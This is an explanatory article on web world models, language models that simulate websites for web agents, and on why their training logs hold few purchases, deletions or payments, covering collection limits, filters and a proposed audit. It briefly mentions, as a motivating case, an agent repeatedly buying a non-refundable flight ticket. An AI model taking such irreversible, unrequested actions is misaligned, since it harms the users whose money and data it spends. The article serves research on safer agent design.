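# Missing destructive actions in the training data of web world models

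## What a web world model learns, and which actions count as destructive

A web agent is a program, built around a large language model, that carries out tasks on websites. It reads the current page, picks a browser action such as clicking or typing, reads the resulting page, and repeats this until the task ends. A web world model, which researchers also call a simulator, is a language model that stands in for the website. Given a page and an action, it predicts the next page, so an agent can plan or practise without touching the real site.

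Developers train simulators on recordings of browsing. Each recording is divided into transitions, which consist of the page before an action, the action, and the page after it. The whole collection is called a transition log. Much of this data comes from crawlers and automated agents on live sites, meaning public websites with real users, money and data. Developers don't want crawlers to buy things, delete accounts or post under someone's name on these sites, so the logs tend to contain few or no records of these actions, even though their results are the ones an agent most needs to foresee.

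### Input, output and training objective

Most simulators read a page as an accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's visible elements. *Web Agents with World Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2024) shows one from a mock shop. It lists the page title (a caffeine-free fruit tea), links such as 'My Account' and 'Sign Out', and a greyed-out 'Search' button, each with a number. The action is a short command that refers to an element by its number. In this example, it clicks the link 'Add to Wish List', and the next tree begins with a new title, 'My Wish List'.

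Simulators differ in what they output. WebWorld (Xiao, Tu and colleagues, *WebWorld*, 2026) writes out the entire next page. Chae and colleagues found this wasteful in their own simulator, WMA, because a tree averaged about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), most of which stayed the same after the action. They trained WMA to describe only the change, in plain language. On 200 benchmark tasks, an agent succeeded 22.0% of the time with these descriptions, 18.0% with no simulated pages, and 14.5% with full predicted trees. Dreamer-7B (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, 2024) also describes the change, but takes a screenshot as input instead of a tree. The simulator in *DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) first describes the change, then applies it to the old tree to produce a complete new page.

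Xiao and colleagues train by maximum likelihood: they look for the model weights that make the following quantity, J, as large as possible.

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{\tau\in D}\;\sum_{0\le t<T}\log P_\theta(s_{t+1}\mid h_t, I)$$

Here θ is the model's weights, and P_θ is the probability the model assigns to a text under those weights. D is the transition log, τ is one recording from it, and T is the number of actions in that recording. I is the instruction the agent was following. The history h_t = (s_0, a_0, …, s_t, a_t) contains every page and action up to and including the latest action, and s_{t+1} is the page the website returned. Dividing by |D|, the number of recordings in the log, gives an average over recordings. Training therefore raises the log-probability of the true next page, given the instruction and the history.

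The formula gives every token equal weight, because the probability of a page is the product of its tokens' probabilities and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. A token in the site's footer therefore counts as much as a token in the line that confirms a payment. The formula also sums only over what D contains, so an action missing from D adds no term. Training corrects the model's guess about that action only indirectly, through whatever carries over from other actions.

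Xiao and colleagues use s for the page, while Ding and colleagues use it for the full state of the web environment and add a function that extracts the part the agent can see. The hidden part includes the server-side state, which is what the site stores but the page does not fully show, such as orders, balances, stock and permissions. A simulator never receives this state and has to infer it from pages.

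### Looking ahead and practising

Web world models were first used to look ahead before acting. The agent proposes several candidate actions, the simulator predicts the result of each, another model scores those results against the task, and the agent takes the highest-scoring action. Gu and colleagues tested this on 100 tasks on real websites, where success rose from 26% to 37% with GPT-4o as the simulator and to 35% with the much smaller Dreamer-7B. On WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted imitation websites, Chae and colleagues saw a rise from 12.8% to 16.6%. Trying actions for real and then going back reached 19.2% there, but it took about 748 seconds per task, compared with 140 for look-ahead, and it requires a site that the researcher can reset. Xiao and colleagues measured smaller gains with WebWorld, between 0.5 and 3.2 points on a set of simple web tasks, and concluded that simulators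 are more useful as a source of training data. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) points out that recordings usually store only the actions taken along a single path, whereas look-ahead needs a prediction for every candidate, including those the recording agent passed over.

The other main use is to have agents practise inside the simulator and then train them on the results. Xiao and colleagues have a language model turn a concrete task, such as booking a flight to London on a given date, into a vague goal, which an agent pursues in WebWorld. The system then writes a new concrete task to match what happened, the agent attempts that task, and the system keeps only successful attempts. Training on 8,000 such trajectories (sequences of pages and actions) raised an 8-billion-parameter model from 9.8% to 20.7% on WebArena. Ding and colleagues use simulated episodes of up to five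 steps for reinforcement learning, in which the agent improves by trial and reward. Their agent reached 31.0% on WebArena, against 26.7% for the best competing method. They had replaced half of the simulated episodes with real expert recordings, since agents trained on simulated episodes alone tended to do worse than agents that had only imitated recordings. Ding and colleagues attribute this to invented content and errors that accumulate from step to step. An agent that practises on an inaccurate payment page will probably learn to handle payments incorrectly.

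### Three tests for a destructive action

A destructive action spends money, deletes data or changes an account on the site's server, and is hard or impossible to undo. We can use three questions to decide whether an action is destructive.

One way to classify an action is by whether it changes the server's state. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025), a search method for web agents, separates temporary state, such as scroll position and open tabs, from persistent state, such as server data and cookies. It detects server changes by watching network traffic after the action. A GET request normally only fetches data, while POST, PUT, DELETE and PATCH requests usually modify it. The signal is useful but rough, since a site may send a POST request just to run a search or count a visit. *WebOperator* calls any action that alters persistent state "destructive", even if it changes only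 browser cookies. That definition is much broader than the one used here and includes logging out.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exactly restoring an earlier state: someone recorded that state in full, the person or agent who acted can write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. Because of the last condition, deleting a public message does not undo it. When exact restoration is impossible, compensation may still help, as when a refund for a flight returns the money, though perhaps not the time or the seat. *Revisable by Design* (2026) calls an action reversible if some inverse action, performed after it, leaves the world exactly as it was, and compensable if no inverse exists but a further action can bring about an acceptable state. It gives creating and deleting a file as a reversible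 pair, but deleting a file can be reversed only if somebody kept the contents, which is Waghmare and Sufi's first condition. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives screen-level examples: ticking a box in an unsent form is reversible, a wrong notification can be compensated for with a cancellation message, and a completed financial settlement can be neither reversed nor compensated for.

People will not always agree on which actions are destructive. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tool ratings in the pair's registry, 75 matched the draft and 67 came out higher, partly because of different assumptions about who might see the change and who could reverse it. This is weak evidence about human disagreement, since Sufi is a co-author and approved most of the ratings in batches from an AI system's proposals, but it does show where the definition leaves room for judgement.

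One test of whether an action is destructive is whether it causes a loss of money or data, including the account itself, its settings and its access rights. This is separate from reversibility, because a mistake that somebody can later compensate for may still do serious harm in the meantime. *WebGuard* (2025), a work on guardrails for web agents, combines the two in a severity scale. Its low level covers minor, reversible consequences for the user alone, and its high level covers significant or irreversible ones that may affect others or carry legal, financial or ethical risk.

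The table applies the three tests to eight everyday actions. The verdicts are a reading of the definition, and a particular site may differ.

| Action | Server's state changes? | User can undo it? | Costs money or data? | Destructive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a menu | No | Yes | No | No |
| Change the display language of an account | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Add an item to a cart | Usually | Yes | No | No |
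| Log out | Yes, the session ends | Yes, by logging in again | No | No |
| Make a private profile public | Yes | The setting, yes; what strangers saw, no | Possibly | Depends on what it exposed |
| Post a public review | Yes | Only in part | No | No, though irreversible |
| Buy a non-refundable ticket | Yes | No | Money | Yes |
| Delete an account | Yes | Rarely | Data | Yes |

*WebGuard* rates changing the language, adding to a cart and logging out as low risk, and posting a public review and deleting an account as high risk. A public review is hard to undo, but it takes neither money nor data from the user, so it falls outside the strict definition of a destructive action. A careful operator would still keep a crawler from posting one, for much the same reasons. A refundable order falls within the definition because it takes the user's money and is hard to undo. The user can get the money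 back only if the seller cooperates, and often after a delay.

### One deletion, written out

Take an invented shop, Harrow Lane Books. A customer has opened the account settings and ticked the confirmation box. The page before the action, as a shortened accessibility tree, is:

```
[1]  RootWebArea 'Account settings - Harrow Lane Books'
[14] link 'My orders'
[15] link 'Sign out'
[31] StaticText 'Store credit: $18.40'
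[41] StaticText 'Closing your account is permanent.'
[42] checkbox 'I understand' checked: True
[43] button 'Delete account'
```

The action is `click [43]`. The page after it is:

```
[1]  RootWebArea 'Harrow Lane Books'
[9]  link 'Sign in'
[12] alert 'Your account is closed.'
[20] heading 'New this week'
```

A WMA-style simulator would describe the same result in words: the shop's home page appears with a notice that the account is closed, and a 'Sign in' link replaces 'My orders' and 'Sign out'. A log would store the transition as just these two pages and the click. Meanwhile, the server has changed as follows.

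| Server-side state | Before the click | After the click |
|---|---|---|
| Customer record | Active | Closed, with permanent erasure due in 30 days |
| Store credit | $18.40 | $0 |
| Saved card and addresses | One card, two addresses | None |
| Past orders | 27, under the customer's name | 27, without a name, for the tax records |
| Parcel in transit | Customer can track and return it | Parcel still arrives, but no account exists to return it through |
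| Session on the customer's phone | Valid | Ended |

Only the first row has a visible effect on the new page, and the page doesn't show the 30-day period. The click meets all three tests because it changes the server's state, the customer loses credit and data, and the customer cannot restore the record, though the shop's staff might be able to within the month.

Hidden state also makes the prediction uncertain. Suppose that the shop refuses to close an account while a parcel is on its way. The settings page does not mention parcels, so the same page and the same click can lead either to the closing notice or to an error message. A simulator that sees only this page can at best divide its probability between the two. Once the account is deleted and the notice disappears, the home page looks the same to the former customer as to anyone who has signed out. If the agent now tries the old password,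 the correct next page is a refusal, and the only clue is in the history h_t. WebWorld receives that history. WMA and the DynaWeb simulator receive only the current page, the action and the instruction, so their input contains no sign of the deletion.

### The actions that motivated simulators

Web world models were originally proposed to help agents avoid irreversible actions. Chae and colleagues open their paper with an agent that repeatedly buys a non-refundable flight ticket, a mistake that people avoid because they can picture losing the money. Gu and colleagues point to sites like Amazon, where an agent can submit orders, create accounts and change privacy settings. An agent that explores by trying actions and then backtracking cannot undo these. Both groups propose that the agent simulate an action's consequences before taking it.

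The proposal works only if the simulator predicts such outcomes well. Gu and colleagues were optimistic because a language model that has read much of the web has already absorbed how sites are built, along with much common sense about what buttons do. Such a model plausibly has a fair idea of what follows a click on "Delete account". Chae and colleagues found that general reading was not enough even for routine steps. They asked four leading models of 2024 to pick the true next page over a similar but wrong one, and the models were right 54.75% of the time on average, where guessing gives 50%. This result led them to train on recorded transitions. The four models are now old, and the test did not single out purchases or deletions, so it does not show how well a current model would predict those outcomes.

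Transitions for irreversible actions are hard to record. Buying a non-refundable ticket is a good case for simulation because nobody can undo the purchase, but for the same reason nobody lets a data collector buy one on a live site. Dreamer-7B and WebWorld both learned largely from automated browsing of public websites. WMA avoided part of the problem because Chae and colleagues recorded its 14,000 WebArena transitions on self-hosted sites, where an agent can place an order without charging anyone. The problem is greatest for simulators of the open web, where Gu and colleagues had located the irreversible actions.

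## How data collection leaves purchases, deletions and payments out

A purchase or a deletion enters a simulator's training data only if the collecting program can reach the right page, has permission to act there, takes the final step, and produces a record that later filtering keeps. Developers of web world models set limits at each of these points, some for safety and others only to keep the data clean. The limits overlap, so removing one would often change little. Xiao and colleagues give the most detail in WebWorld (February 2026), which includes their counts, prompts and filtering rules.

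### Why automated visitors usually only read

Programs that browse the web had to avoid changing things long before web agents existed. HTTP, the protocol browsers and websites use to communicate, separates safe request methods from unsafe ones. Under RFC 9110, the 2022 version of the standard, a method is safe if it is essentially read-only, meaning that the client neither requests nor expects a change on the server. GET is safe, and POST, PUT and DELETE are not. This distinction is meant to let search engine crawlers, and programs that load pages in advance, fetch any link they find without doing harm. It works only if site owners cooperate. If an address ends in something like "do=delete", the standard requires the site owner to make sure that fetching it deletes nothing.

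In May 2005, developers of web applications, including the makers of the project-management tool Basecamp, reported that Google's Web Accelerator was erasing their customers' data. The free program sped up browsing by fetching the links on a page before the user clicked them, and it was following "delete" links. The developers had built these links as ordinary GET requests, which are supposed only to retrieve data. Many of the links opened a pop-up that asked for confirmation, but the accelerator fetched the address without triggering it. Search crawlers had rarely caused such losses because they visited sites without logging in, whereas the accelerator ran in the browser of a logged-in user. The evidence consists of developers' own accounts, but the mechanism follows directly from how the links worked.

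A crawler that only follows links can rely on the rule that GET requests should not make changes, except on the occasional badly built site. A program that collects data for a web world model lacks this protection because it has to press buttons and fill in forms to record what they do, and any button may send a POST request. Researchers could block every unsafe request at the network level. This would stop all properly built purchases and deletions, but also most additions to a cart and some searches. Neither Xiao and colleagues nor Gu and colleagues, who built Dreamer-7B, describe such a block. They use other methods to keep their collectors from doing harm.

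### What WebWorld's million items contain

Xiao and colleagues present WebWorld as a simulator trained on more than a million real-world trajectories, but their breakdown is more mixed. The shares in this table are calculated from the counts and file sizes they list.

| Part of the training data | Items | Share of items | Share of file size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crawling | 293,511 | 27.7% | 43.2% |
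| Exploration by agents | 38,356 | 3.6% | 20.4% |
| Execution of set tasks | 94,001 | 8.9% | 16.1% |
| Other groups' agent recordings | 37,568 | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| Pages converted to other formats | 47,855 | 4.5% | 7.9% |
| Chat, question answering and summaries of page changes | 547,758 | 51.7% | 11.0% |
| Total as published | 1,059,348 | 100% | 100% |

In their text, Xiao and colleagues give 43.3% for crawling, 20.4% for exploration and 16.1% for set tasks. These figures match the file sizes, not the number of items. File size is a reasonable guide to how much each part influences the model, since training gives every token equal weight, but the number of items better reflects how often a collector had a chance to encounter a purchase or a deletion. By number of items, over half of the data set is general chat and similar text, included to preserve the model's ordinary conversational abilities.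 The converted pages repeat existing recordings in formats such as HTML, so they add no new actions. The three kinds of browsing that the group did itself total 425,868 items, or 40% of the data set.

The random crawlers started from addresses in FineWeb and CCI 3.0, two large collections of English and Chinese web text for training language models. On each site, a crawler took random actions on the current page, such as clicking a button, filling in a field or choosing from a drop-down list, and stopped after three to ten steps. The exploring agents were language models that set their own goals and could take up to 30 steps. For the set tasks, a language model looked at a website, proposed tasks a user might want to do there, such as booking a flight, and wrote variations and paraphrases of them. Agents then attempted the tasks, and Xiao and colleagues kept only the successful attempts.

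It is unclear whether agents carried out the set tasks on live or benchmark websites. According to the main text, they used the websites for which the language model wrote the tasks, but the table of training data gives the source as "Benchmarks (Synthetic)" and has a cross in the column for real websites. Researchers who host a benchmark site themselves can let an agent complete an order on it. If some of the 94,001 trajectories came from such sites, WebWorld's training data may include some completed purchases. If they came from live sites, a successful flight booking must have ended before payment.

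### Logged out and without a card

Deleting an account, cancelling an order and changing a password all require an account, and the collectors generally don't have one. Xiao and colleagues took their data only from publicly accessible pages. Their crawler also respected robots.txt, a file in which a site lists the addresses that crawlers should leave alone. Online shops often list their cart, checkout and account pages there, so a crawler that checks the file before every page load would stop before the checkout. Xiao and colleagues also didn't supply invented identities for filling in forms. They mention this as a privacy matter, because real personal information may remain in the data, but it also left the crawler with no coherent name, address or card number to enter.

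Developers of agents set similar limits when they choose tasks. *Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025) describes a small Microsoft model that operates a browser from screenshots. To train it, the researchers had a language model propose tasks for public websites. They kept the tasks that an agent could complete without logging in or getting past a paywall, and that a program could check automatically. When they did not enforce these criteria, up to 29% of the proposed tasks were impossible to carry out or verify, including investing in cryptocurrency and applying for a credit card. The criteria remove such tasks before an agent attempts them.

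Recording without logging in excludes deletions more thoroughly than purchases. Many shops let guests buy things, but visitors can usually delete only what belongs to them, and a logged-out visitor has almost nothing on the site except what the visit created, such as an item in a cart or a search filter. Most clicks on "Remove" or "Delete" in logged-out recordings are therefore probably harmless and can be reversed with another click. A simulator trained on these recordings may learn to associate the words mainly with minor, reversible changes. This is an inference from how the data was collected, as nobody appears to have counted these clicks.

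Collectors also cannot reach some sites. For *WebEvolver*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulator and an agent together on live websites. When they tested the agent, they had to leave out 48 sites from Mind2Web, a widely used set of web tasks, because the sites blocked their network address or did not serve their region. By a rough count, about twenty of these exist mainly to sell or book something, including United, Delta, Ryanair, StubHub, Six Flags and the restaurant-booking service Resy. These exclusions applied to testing, but the group gathered its training data with the same agent system, so the same sites were probably hard to reach then too.

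WebWorld's crawl also began with a selection of sites. Only 15.7% of the original addresses passed the first check, which tested whether the site was reachable. Xiao and colleagues then removed sites with banned keywords, for instance on gambling, where paying money is the main activity. A language model scored the rest on whether the page loaded, how suitable the content was, how much there was to interact with and how well the page was built. A bank's public pages could pass all of these checks, but its transfers would still be behind a login.

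### What random clicking can reach

Xiao and colleagues do not list forbidden actions for the random crawler, which produced most of the browsing they did themselves, so what it could reach has to be inferred. To buy something from a shop that allows guest checkout, the crawler would have to open a product, add it to the cart, go to the checkout, enter an email address, name, street, town, postcode, card number, expiry date and security code, and then place the order. Those are twelve actions, and the crawler stopped after ten at most. It would also need a card that the bank accepts. An ordinary guest purchase was therefore out of reach even without a ban.

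An account would change this, and a rough calculation shows by how much. Suppose that every page offers m possible actions, that the crawler picks among them at random, and that a destructive action requires k particular clicks in the right order, with other clicks allowed in between. The expected number E of such actions in N crawls of n steps is then at most

$$E \le N\binom{n}{k}\frac{1}{m^{k}}$$

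The binomial coefficient counts the ways to spread the k clicks over the n steps, and 1/m^k is the chance that the crawler picks the right action each time. With N = 293,511, n = 10 and an illustrative m = 50, the limit would be about 280 purchases if the crawler had an account with a saved card and a purchase took three clicks (the product, "Buy now" and "Place order"). If deleting an account took four clicks, the limit would be about ten deletions.

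These estimates are probably too high, because they assume that every site has accounts, that every crawl runs for the full ten steps, and that pages have fewer clickable elements than many do. Even so, a random crawler with a login could place a few hundred unwanted orders, which is why researchers don't give it one. They would also gain little by doing so, since a few hundred purchases and about ten deletions would be a tiny share of the log.

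Within ten steps, the crawler can still add an item to a cart and remove it, answer a poll, or submit a comment or newsletter form with only one or two fields, all without logging in. None of these actions is strictly destructive. The crawler would also run into barriers, such as a sign-in page after clicking "My account" or a message about required fields after submitting an empty form. These transitions are realistic for a visitor without an account, but an agent working for a logged-in customer would see different ones.

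Dreamer-7B's data came from a larger crawl of the same kind. Gu and colleagues sampled starting addresses from the October 2024 index of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and collected 3,160,247 interactions from about 1.25 million different addresses. Clicks make up 84.0% of the interactions, hovering 7.6%, typing 6.9% and choosing from a list 1.5%. These categories describe what the mouse or keyboard does, so opening a menu and confirming an order would both count as clicks. The average interaction was the fourth or fifth in its sequence, which is early for a checkout.

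Gu and colleagues picked actions partly at random, but favoured clicks and gave priority to elements that had just appeared on the page, such as a button that becomes visible when the pointer rests on a menu. This rule would often lead a crawler to click through a confirmation box, because the "Yes, delete" button is new when the box opens. The only typing method they describe used a language model to write plausible search queries. Search terms are of no use in an address or card field, so the crawler could seldom have reached a confirmation that mattered.

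### What the exploring agents were told not to do

A language model that sets its own goals is much more likely than a random crawler to reach a checkout, and Xiao and colleagues do state bans for their exploring agents. They wrote four prompts for these agents, each meant to produce a different pattern of browsing, and the bans differ between prompts.

| Prompt | What the agent should do | What the agent must not do |
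|---|---|---|
| Self-proposed task | Think of a concrete goal that a real user might have on this page, and pursue it | High-risk or privacy-sensitive operations, with payments as the example |
| Long-horizon dependency | Fill in forms and choose options so that later pages depend on earlier steps, for example by selecting a size and colour and adding the item to the cart | No ban printed |
| Composite action | Combine typing, selecting and clicking in one task, for example by filtering a search or adding a chosen size to the cart | Payments, use of real sensitive personal information, high-risk privacy actions |
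| Curiosity | Visit as many menus, sections and features as possible | Destructive actions in general; submitting forms, posting, paying, deleting, registering, logging in |

The curiosity prompt rules out nearly every action that could change data on a server, including many that aren't destructive. An agent that may not submit forms won't record what happens when a form is incomplete or a booking date is no longer available. The prompt also encourages the agent to use a site's search box, which is itself a form, so the agent has to work out which forms it may not submit.

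The two prompts that forbid payments do not name deleting something or posting a comment, though either might fall under "high-risk" operations. Whether an agent deleted or posted anything would have depended on how risky it judged the action to be and on whether the site allowed it without an account.

Xiao and colleagues meant the long-horizon prompt to correct simulators' tendency to forget what a user entered several pages earlier. They tell the agent to prefer actions that change the current page over links to new pages, and they value filling in a three-step form far above clicking on three unrelated news stories. The printed prompt doesn't ban destructive actions, so an agent could in principle go on from the cart to a guest checkout. But they also tell the agent to back out of dead ends by undoing its latest action, so that the log contains the page before, the reversal and the restored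 page. The prompt's motto begins "Modify, build state, then backtrack". An agent that follows this advice will look for actions it can undo, so it will tend to skip destructive ones. The prompt may therefore yield almost as few destructive transitions as the others, though it should yield many more carts.

Xiao and colleagues do not break down the 38,356 exploration trajectories by prompt or report how often agents ignored a ban. The bans cover only 3.6% of the items. The random crawler supplied almost eight times as many, and it made no purchases because it had no account or card and took few steps. For the set tasks, Xiao and colleagues print no separate list of forbidden actions, and their general prompt for a web agent does not ban paying or logging in. Fang and colleagues also print their agent's prompt in full, and it has no such ban either. It limits the agent to clicking, typing,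 waiting, going back, restarting from a search page and giving an answer. It contains no passwords, addresses or card details, so an agent that reached a payment form would have had to make them up.

### Stopping before the last step

Some collectors stop an agent shortly before it completes its task. Awadallah and colleagues define a "critical point" as any binding transaction or agreement for which an agent would need the user's permission. This includes using personal information to complete a purchase or reservation, writing to someone as a person would (such as in an email or a job application), and committing to something that is difficult to reverse. When booking a flight, the agent reaches the critical point after it has found the flight but before it has bought anything. Critical points include more than destructive actions, since they also cover table reservations and job applications.

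One agent plans each task and supervises another that operates the browser. After every step, the supervisor compares screenshots and fills in a short record, with one entry for whether the run has reached a critical point. This entry overrides all the others, including any finding that the task is incomplete. When it marks a critical point, the system disables every action except stopping, and the browsing agent has to explain in its own words why it can't continue. Awadallah and colleagues chose this over inserting a stop command because they want the trained model to recognise critical points on unfamiliar sites.

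The Fara-7B paper says that strictly enforcing the rule leaves no training data on behaviour beyond a critical point, and that the model may not behave as expected there. This is the most direct acknowledgement of the gap in this group of works, although it concerns an agent and not a simulator. However, a run can continue past a critical point if another language model, playing the user, gives approval or supplies personal details. The statement that no such data exists presumably refers to runs in which no real or simulated user gave permission.

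A collector that never logs in doesn't record the account settings page, whereas one that stops just before paying records the checkout page many times, with the chosen flight, the price and a "Pay now" button. It never records a click on that button or the page that follows. A simulator trained on such recordings could become very good at producing checkout pages and still have no examples of what happens when a user pays. A person who judged the simulator by the realism of its checkout page might not notice this gap.

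### What the filters discard afterwards

After collection, Xiao and colleagues delete every transition in which the page looks the same before and after the action. This is reasonable, because slow connections and failed page loads produce records that falsely show a click doing nothing. But comparing the two pages can't distinguish a failed page load from an action the site rejected. Suppose a customer of Harrow Lane Books, the invented shop from the earlier example, presses "Delete account" while a parcel is on its way. If the shop displays a written error message, the accessibility tree changes and the transition is kept. If the server does nothing in response to the click, or the page only turns the button's border red, the tree probably stays the same and the filter removes the transition. The filter also removes some successful actions, such as a click on "Save" that stores the new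 settings without changing the page.

The remaining transitions therefore overrepresent clicks that had a visible effect. This may contribute to the overly optimistic predictions that Xiao and colleagues report for WebWorld, but they do not say how many transitions the rule removed or what kinds of action those transitions recorded. A record of network traffic, which the *WebOperator* search method uses to detect changes on the server, would distinguish clicks that the server refused from clicks that never reached it.

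Gu and colleagues removed failed interactions, pages that block automated browsers, and "potentially harmful data" from Dreamer-7B's data. They do not define "potentially harmful data". It could mean pages with harmful content or recordings of actions that did harm, and only a filter for the second would remove purchases and deletions. The filter for blocked pages may matter more. Sites tend to check for automated visitors before login, registration and payment pages, so the records this filter deletes are probably concentrated on those pages.

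Ding and colleagues similarly cleaned the data for the simulator in DynaWeb, their reinforcement-learning system, by removing recordings with missing pages, invalid actions or inconsistent transitions. A correct record can look inconsistent when the result depends on hidden server-side state. For example, a shop may close one account and refuse to close another, even though the two pages are identical. A cleaning rule that allows only one result for each action on a page would drop one of these records, most likely the rarer refusal.

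Filters that keep only successful attempts have the clearest measured effect. WebWorld used one on its set tasks, and WebEvolver used one on its training data. Awadallah and colleagues published how many attempts their filter kept, and the next table gives some of their figures. BrowserBase is a commercial service that runs browsers in the cloud.

| Type of task | Attempts judged successful | Average number of actions when successful | Trajectories used in training |
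|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks found by exploring random sites (ClueWeb22 addresses) | 43% | 5.1 | 80,800 |
| Restaurant reservations and orders | 31% | 23.0 | 4,400 |
| Hotels | 13% | 28.2 | 3,600 |
| Shopping for one item | 9% | 10.2 | 3,600 |
| The same, through BrowserBase | 35% | 11.3 | 2,600 |
| Flights | 3% | 21.3 | 1,700 |
| The same, through BrowserBase | 11% | 25.2 | 1,000 or fewer |

Tasks that lead towards a payment fail far more often than general exploration, even though a successful attempt ends before the payment. As a result, about 101,500 of Fara-7B's 145,000 training trajectories came from tasks on random sites, including 20,700 from a second list of addresses. The success rate for shopping almost quadrupled when the browser ran on BrowserBase, which suggests that many of the failures come from sites blocking automated browsers and not from the agent's mistakes. Awadallah and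 colleagues do not present this as a controlled comparison, and the two sets of tasks may have differed in other ways.

A success filter also removes many failures that a simulator needs in its training data. A declined card, a sold-out seat or an expired discount code will often end an attempt without success, and the filter then discards the whole recording, including the page that showed the refusal. The filter's effect also depends on how success is defined. Fang and colleagues used a language model to judge their agent's attempts, and the judge's instructions list searching, verifying information, comparing prices and checking availability as typical tasks, none of which requires changing anything on the server.

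Length limits discard the ends of long tasks, where payment happens. Xiao and colleagues dropped trajectories longer than 30 turns or 30,000 tokens and limited training sequences to 20,000 tokens. Chae and colleagues measured about 4,000 tokens per page on WebArena. If pages in live shops are about as long, 20,000 tokens hold about five of them, while Awadallah and colleagues' successful shopping runs took ten or eleven actions to reach the point of purchase. This comparison is rough, because the two groups count steps differently and real pages vary a great deal. But it suggests that a complete purchase, if a collector had ever recorded one, would have had a fair chance of being too long to use.

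### Data sets that pass the gap on

Collecting browsing data is expensive, so groups reuse each other's data and inherit its omissions. Xiao and colleagues used Mind2Web's training tasks as seeds for new tasks, and Fang and colleagues included them in a set of 1,516 queries. The gap in WebWorld's main data also carries over to a second stage of training, in which Xiao and colleagues teach the model to reason before it predicts. They drew the 1,000 examples for this stage at random from the main data, so an action that is rare there will be rare or absent in the examples too.

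Ding and colleagues took all the browsing data for their simulator from *NNetNav* (Murty, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), in which an agent explores a website without a task. A language model then writes an instruction that fits what the agent did, and the system abandons an episode when it can't describe the steps so far as a meaningful sub-task. This rule is unrelated to risk, so a completed purchase would pass because it is easy to describe ("buy the blue mug"). Aimless clicking around a payment form that keeps returning errors would be harder to describe, and the system would be more likely to abandon that episode.

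Ding and colleagues trained two versions of their simulator, one on NNetNav's recordings of live websites and the other on its recordings of WebArena's self-hosted sites. The live-site recordings inherit every restriction that the original collectors observed, while the self-hosted recordings may include some completed orders and deletions. The two simulators share a name and a training method, but they may differ considerably in what they learned about purchases. Gu and colleagues also used both kinds of site. After training the general Dreamer-7B on live sites, they ran their crawler on three self-hosted sites (classified advertisements, a forum and a shop), collected 25,000 interactions on each, and trained a specialised version for each site.

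WebEvolver relies most heavily on a simulator with gaps of this kind. Fang and colleagues trained the simulator on tasks that their agent had completed on live websites. To make the agent's practice in the simulator more varied, they used only tasks it had failed on the live sites. Some of these failures were surely ordinary mistakes, but others may have come from a login page, a blocked address or a form that the agent could not fill in. For those tasks, the simulator had to produce pages that no successful recording contained. The added practice raised the agent's success rate on the WebVoyager benchmark from 38.7% to 42.5%. However, Fang and colleagues excluded the benchmark's Amazon, Booking.com and Google Flights tasks, so the gain gives little indication of how well the practice prepared the agent for paying.

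## How to measure what a transition log is missing

The collection rules and filters suggest that simulators learn from very few purchases and deletions, but nobody appears to have published a count. Developers publish statistics about the mouse and keyboard actions in their logs and the topics of the websites, but not about whether an action changed anything on the server.

### What the published counts leave out

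Xiao and colleagues divide WebWorld's actions into 20 types. Clicks make up 77.29%, loading an address directly 10.06%, filling in a field 5.12% and scrolling 0.88%. In Dreamer-7B's data, 84.0% of actions are clicks and none are scrolls, because Gu and colleagues removed scroll actions that did little for agents' performance. Neither breakdown separates harmless clicks from destructive ones. The share of clicks doesn't set an upper limit on destructive actions either, because about 0.55% of WebWorld's actions are key presses, and pressing Enter in a form can submit it.

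Xiao and colleagues also chart the topics of the websites. A crawler can record thousands of product pages without placing an order, so a large share of e-commerce sites doesn't show that the simulator has learned how shopping works.

An auditor could search either the WebWorld or the Dreamer-7B log for clicks on "Place order", because WebWorld's accessibility trees contain the text of most buttons and each Dreamer-7B record has a written description of the element and the change that followed. Neither paper describes saving network traffic, so an auditor who wants to know which requests a click sent would have to collect new data.

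### Defining the labels

There is no standard audit for transition logs, but researchers who build guardrails for agents have developed most of the necessary methods. The first step is to choose labels that describe the consequences of actions, such as those in *WebGuard*, published in July 2025. It uses SAFE for trivial effects that the user can undo at once, such as typing a review without submitting it; LOW for minor, reversible effects; and HIGH for serious ones.

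HIGH is broader than "destructive", since it includes sending an email and scheduling a test drive. An audit needs a further label for actions that make the user lose money, data or access. It should also record whether the server accepted the action, refused it, or left the result unclear. A simulator trained on a log with fifty completed payments and no declined cards would still model payments poorly.

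Waghmare and Sufi rate actions from R0 to R4 based on whether someone can undo them. R1 requires exact restoration, while R2 allows a limited difference that the user accepts. Their classifier assigns R4, the most severe level, to any action it doesn't recognise. That is a sensible default for a program that is about to act, but it would inflate the count in an audit. An auditor should instead label such cases "unknown" and report the total with and without them. Because Sufi's ratings matched the draft labels only about half the time, it would also be wise for two people to label the same small batch and settle their disagreements before the main audit.

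### Drawing the sample

The auditor first removes everything that isn't browsing, which in WebWorld is more than half of the items. The auditor then draws transitions at random, at most one from each recording, because neighbouring transitions are similar and add little information. Each source should be sampled separately and its results weighted by the number of transitions it contributed. Otherwise the random crawler's recordings would leave few of the exploring agents' recordings in the sample, and those agents were more likely to reach a checkout.

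A random sample will probably miss rare actions, so the auditor should also search the whole log for clicks on elements containing words such as "pay", "place order", "delete" and "close account", and examine every match. The word list has to cover every language in the log. WebWorld's random crawl, for example, includes 57,837 recordings of Chinese websites.

The same search can count how often a final button appeared and nobody clicked it. If "Place order" is visible on 10,000 pages and the log contains no clicks on it, the collectors were reaching the checkout and stopping there, so they need permission and a means of payment. If the button almost never appears, they were not getting that far, and they also need longer recordings or an account.

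### Labelling each transition

Three signals help to show what an action did, and each has its own errors.

| Signal | What it can detect | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the element | Clearly named actions, such as "Delete account" | "Checkout" may only open the next page, "Continue" may charge a saved card, and some icons have no text |
| Request method | POST, PUT, PATCH or DELETE requests sent after the click | Some searches use POST, and some badly built sites delete data through GET |
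| Comparison of the pages before and after | Confirmation messages, missing items and changed balances | The server's state can change without any visible effect |

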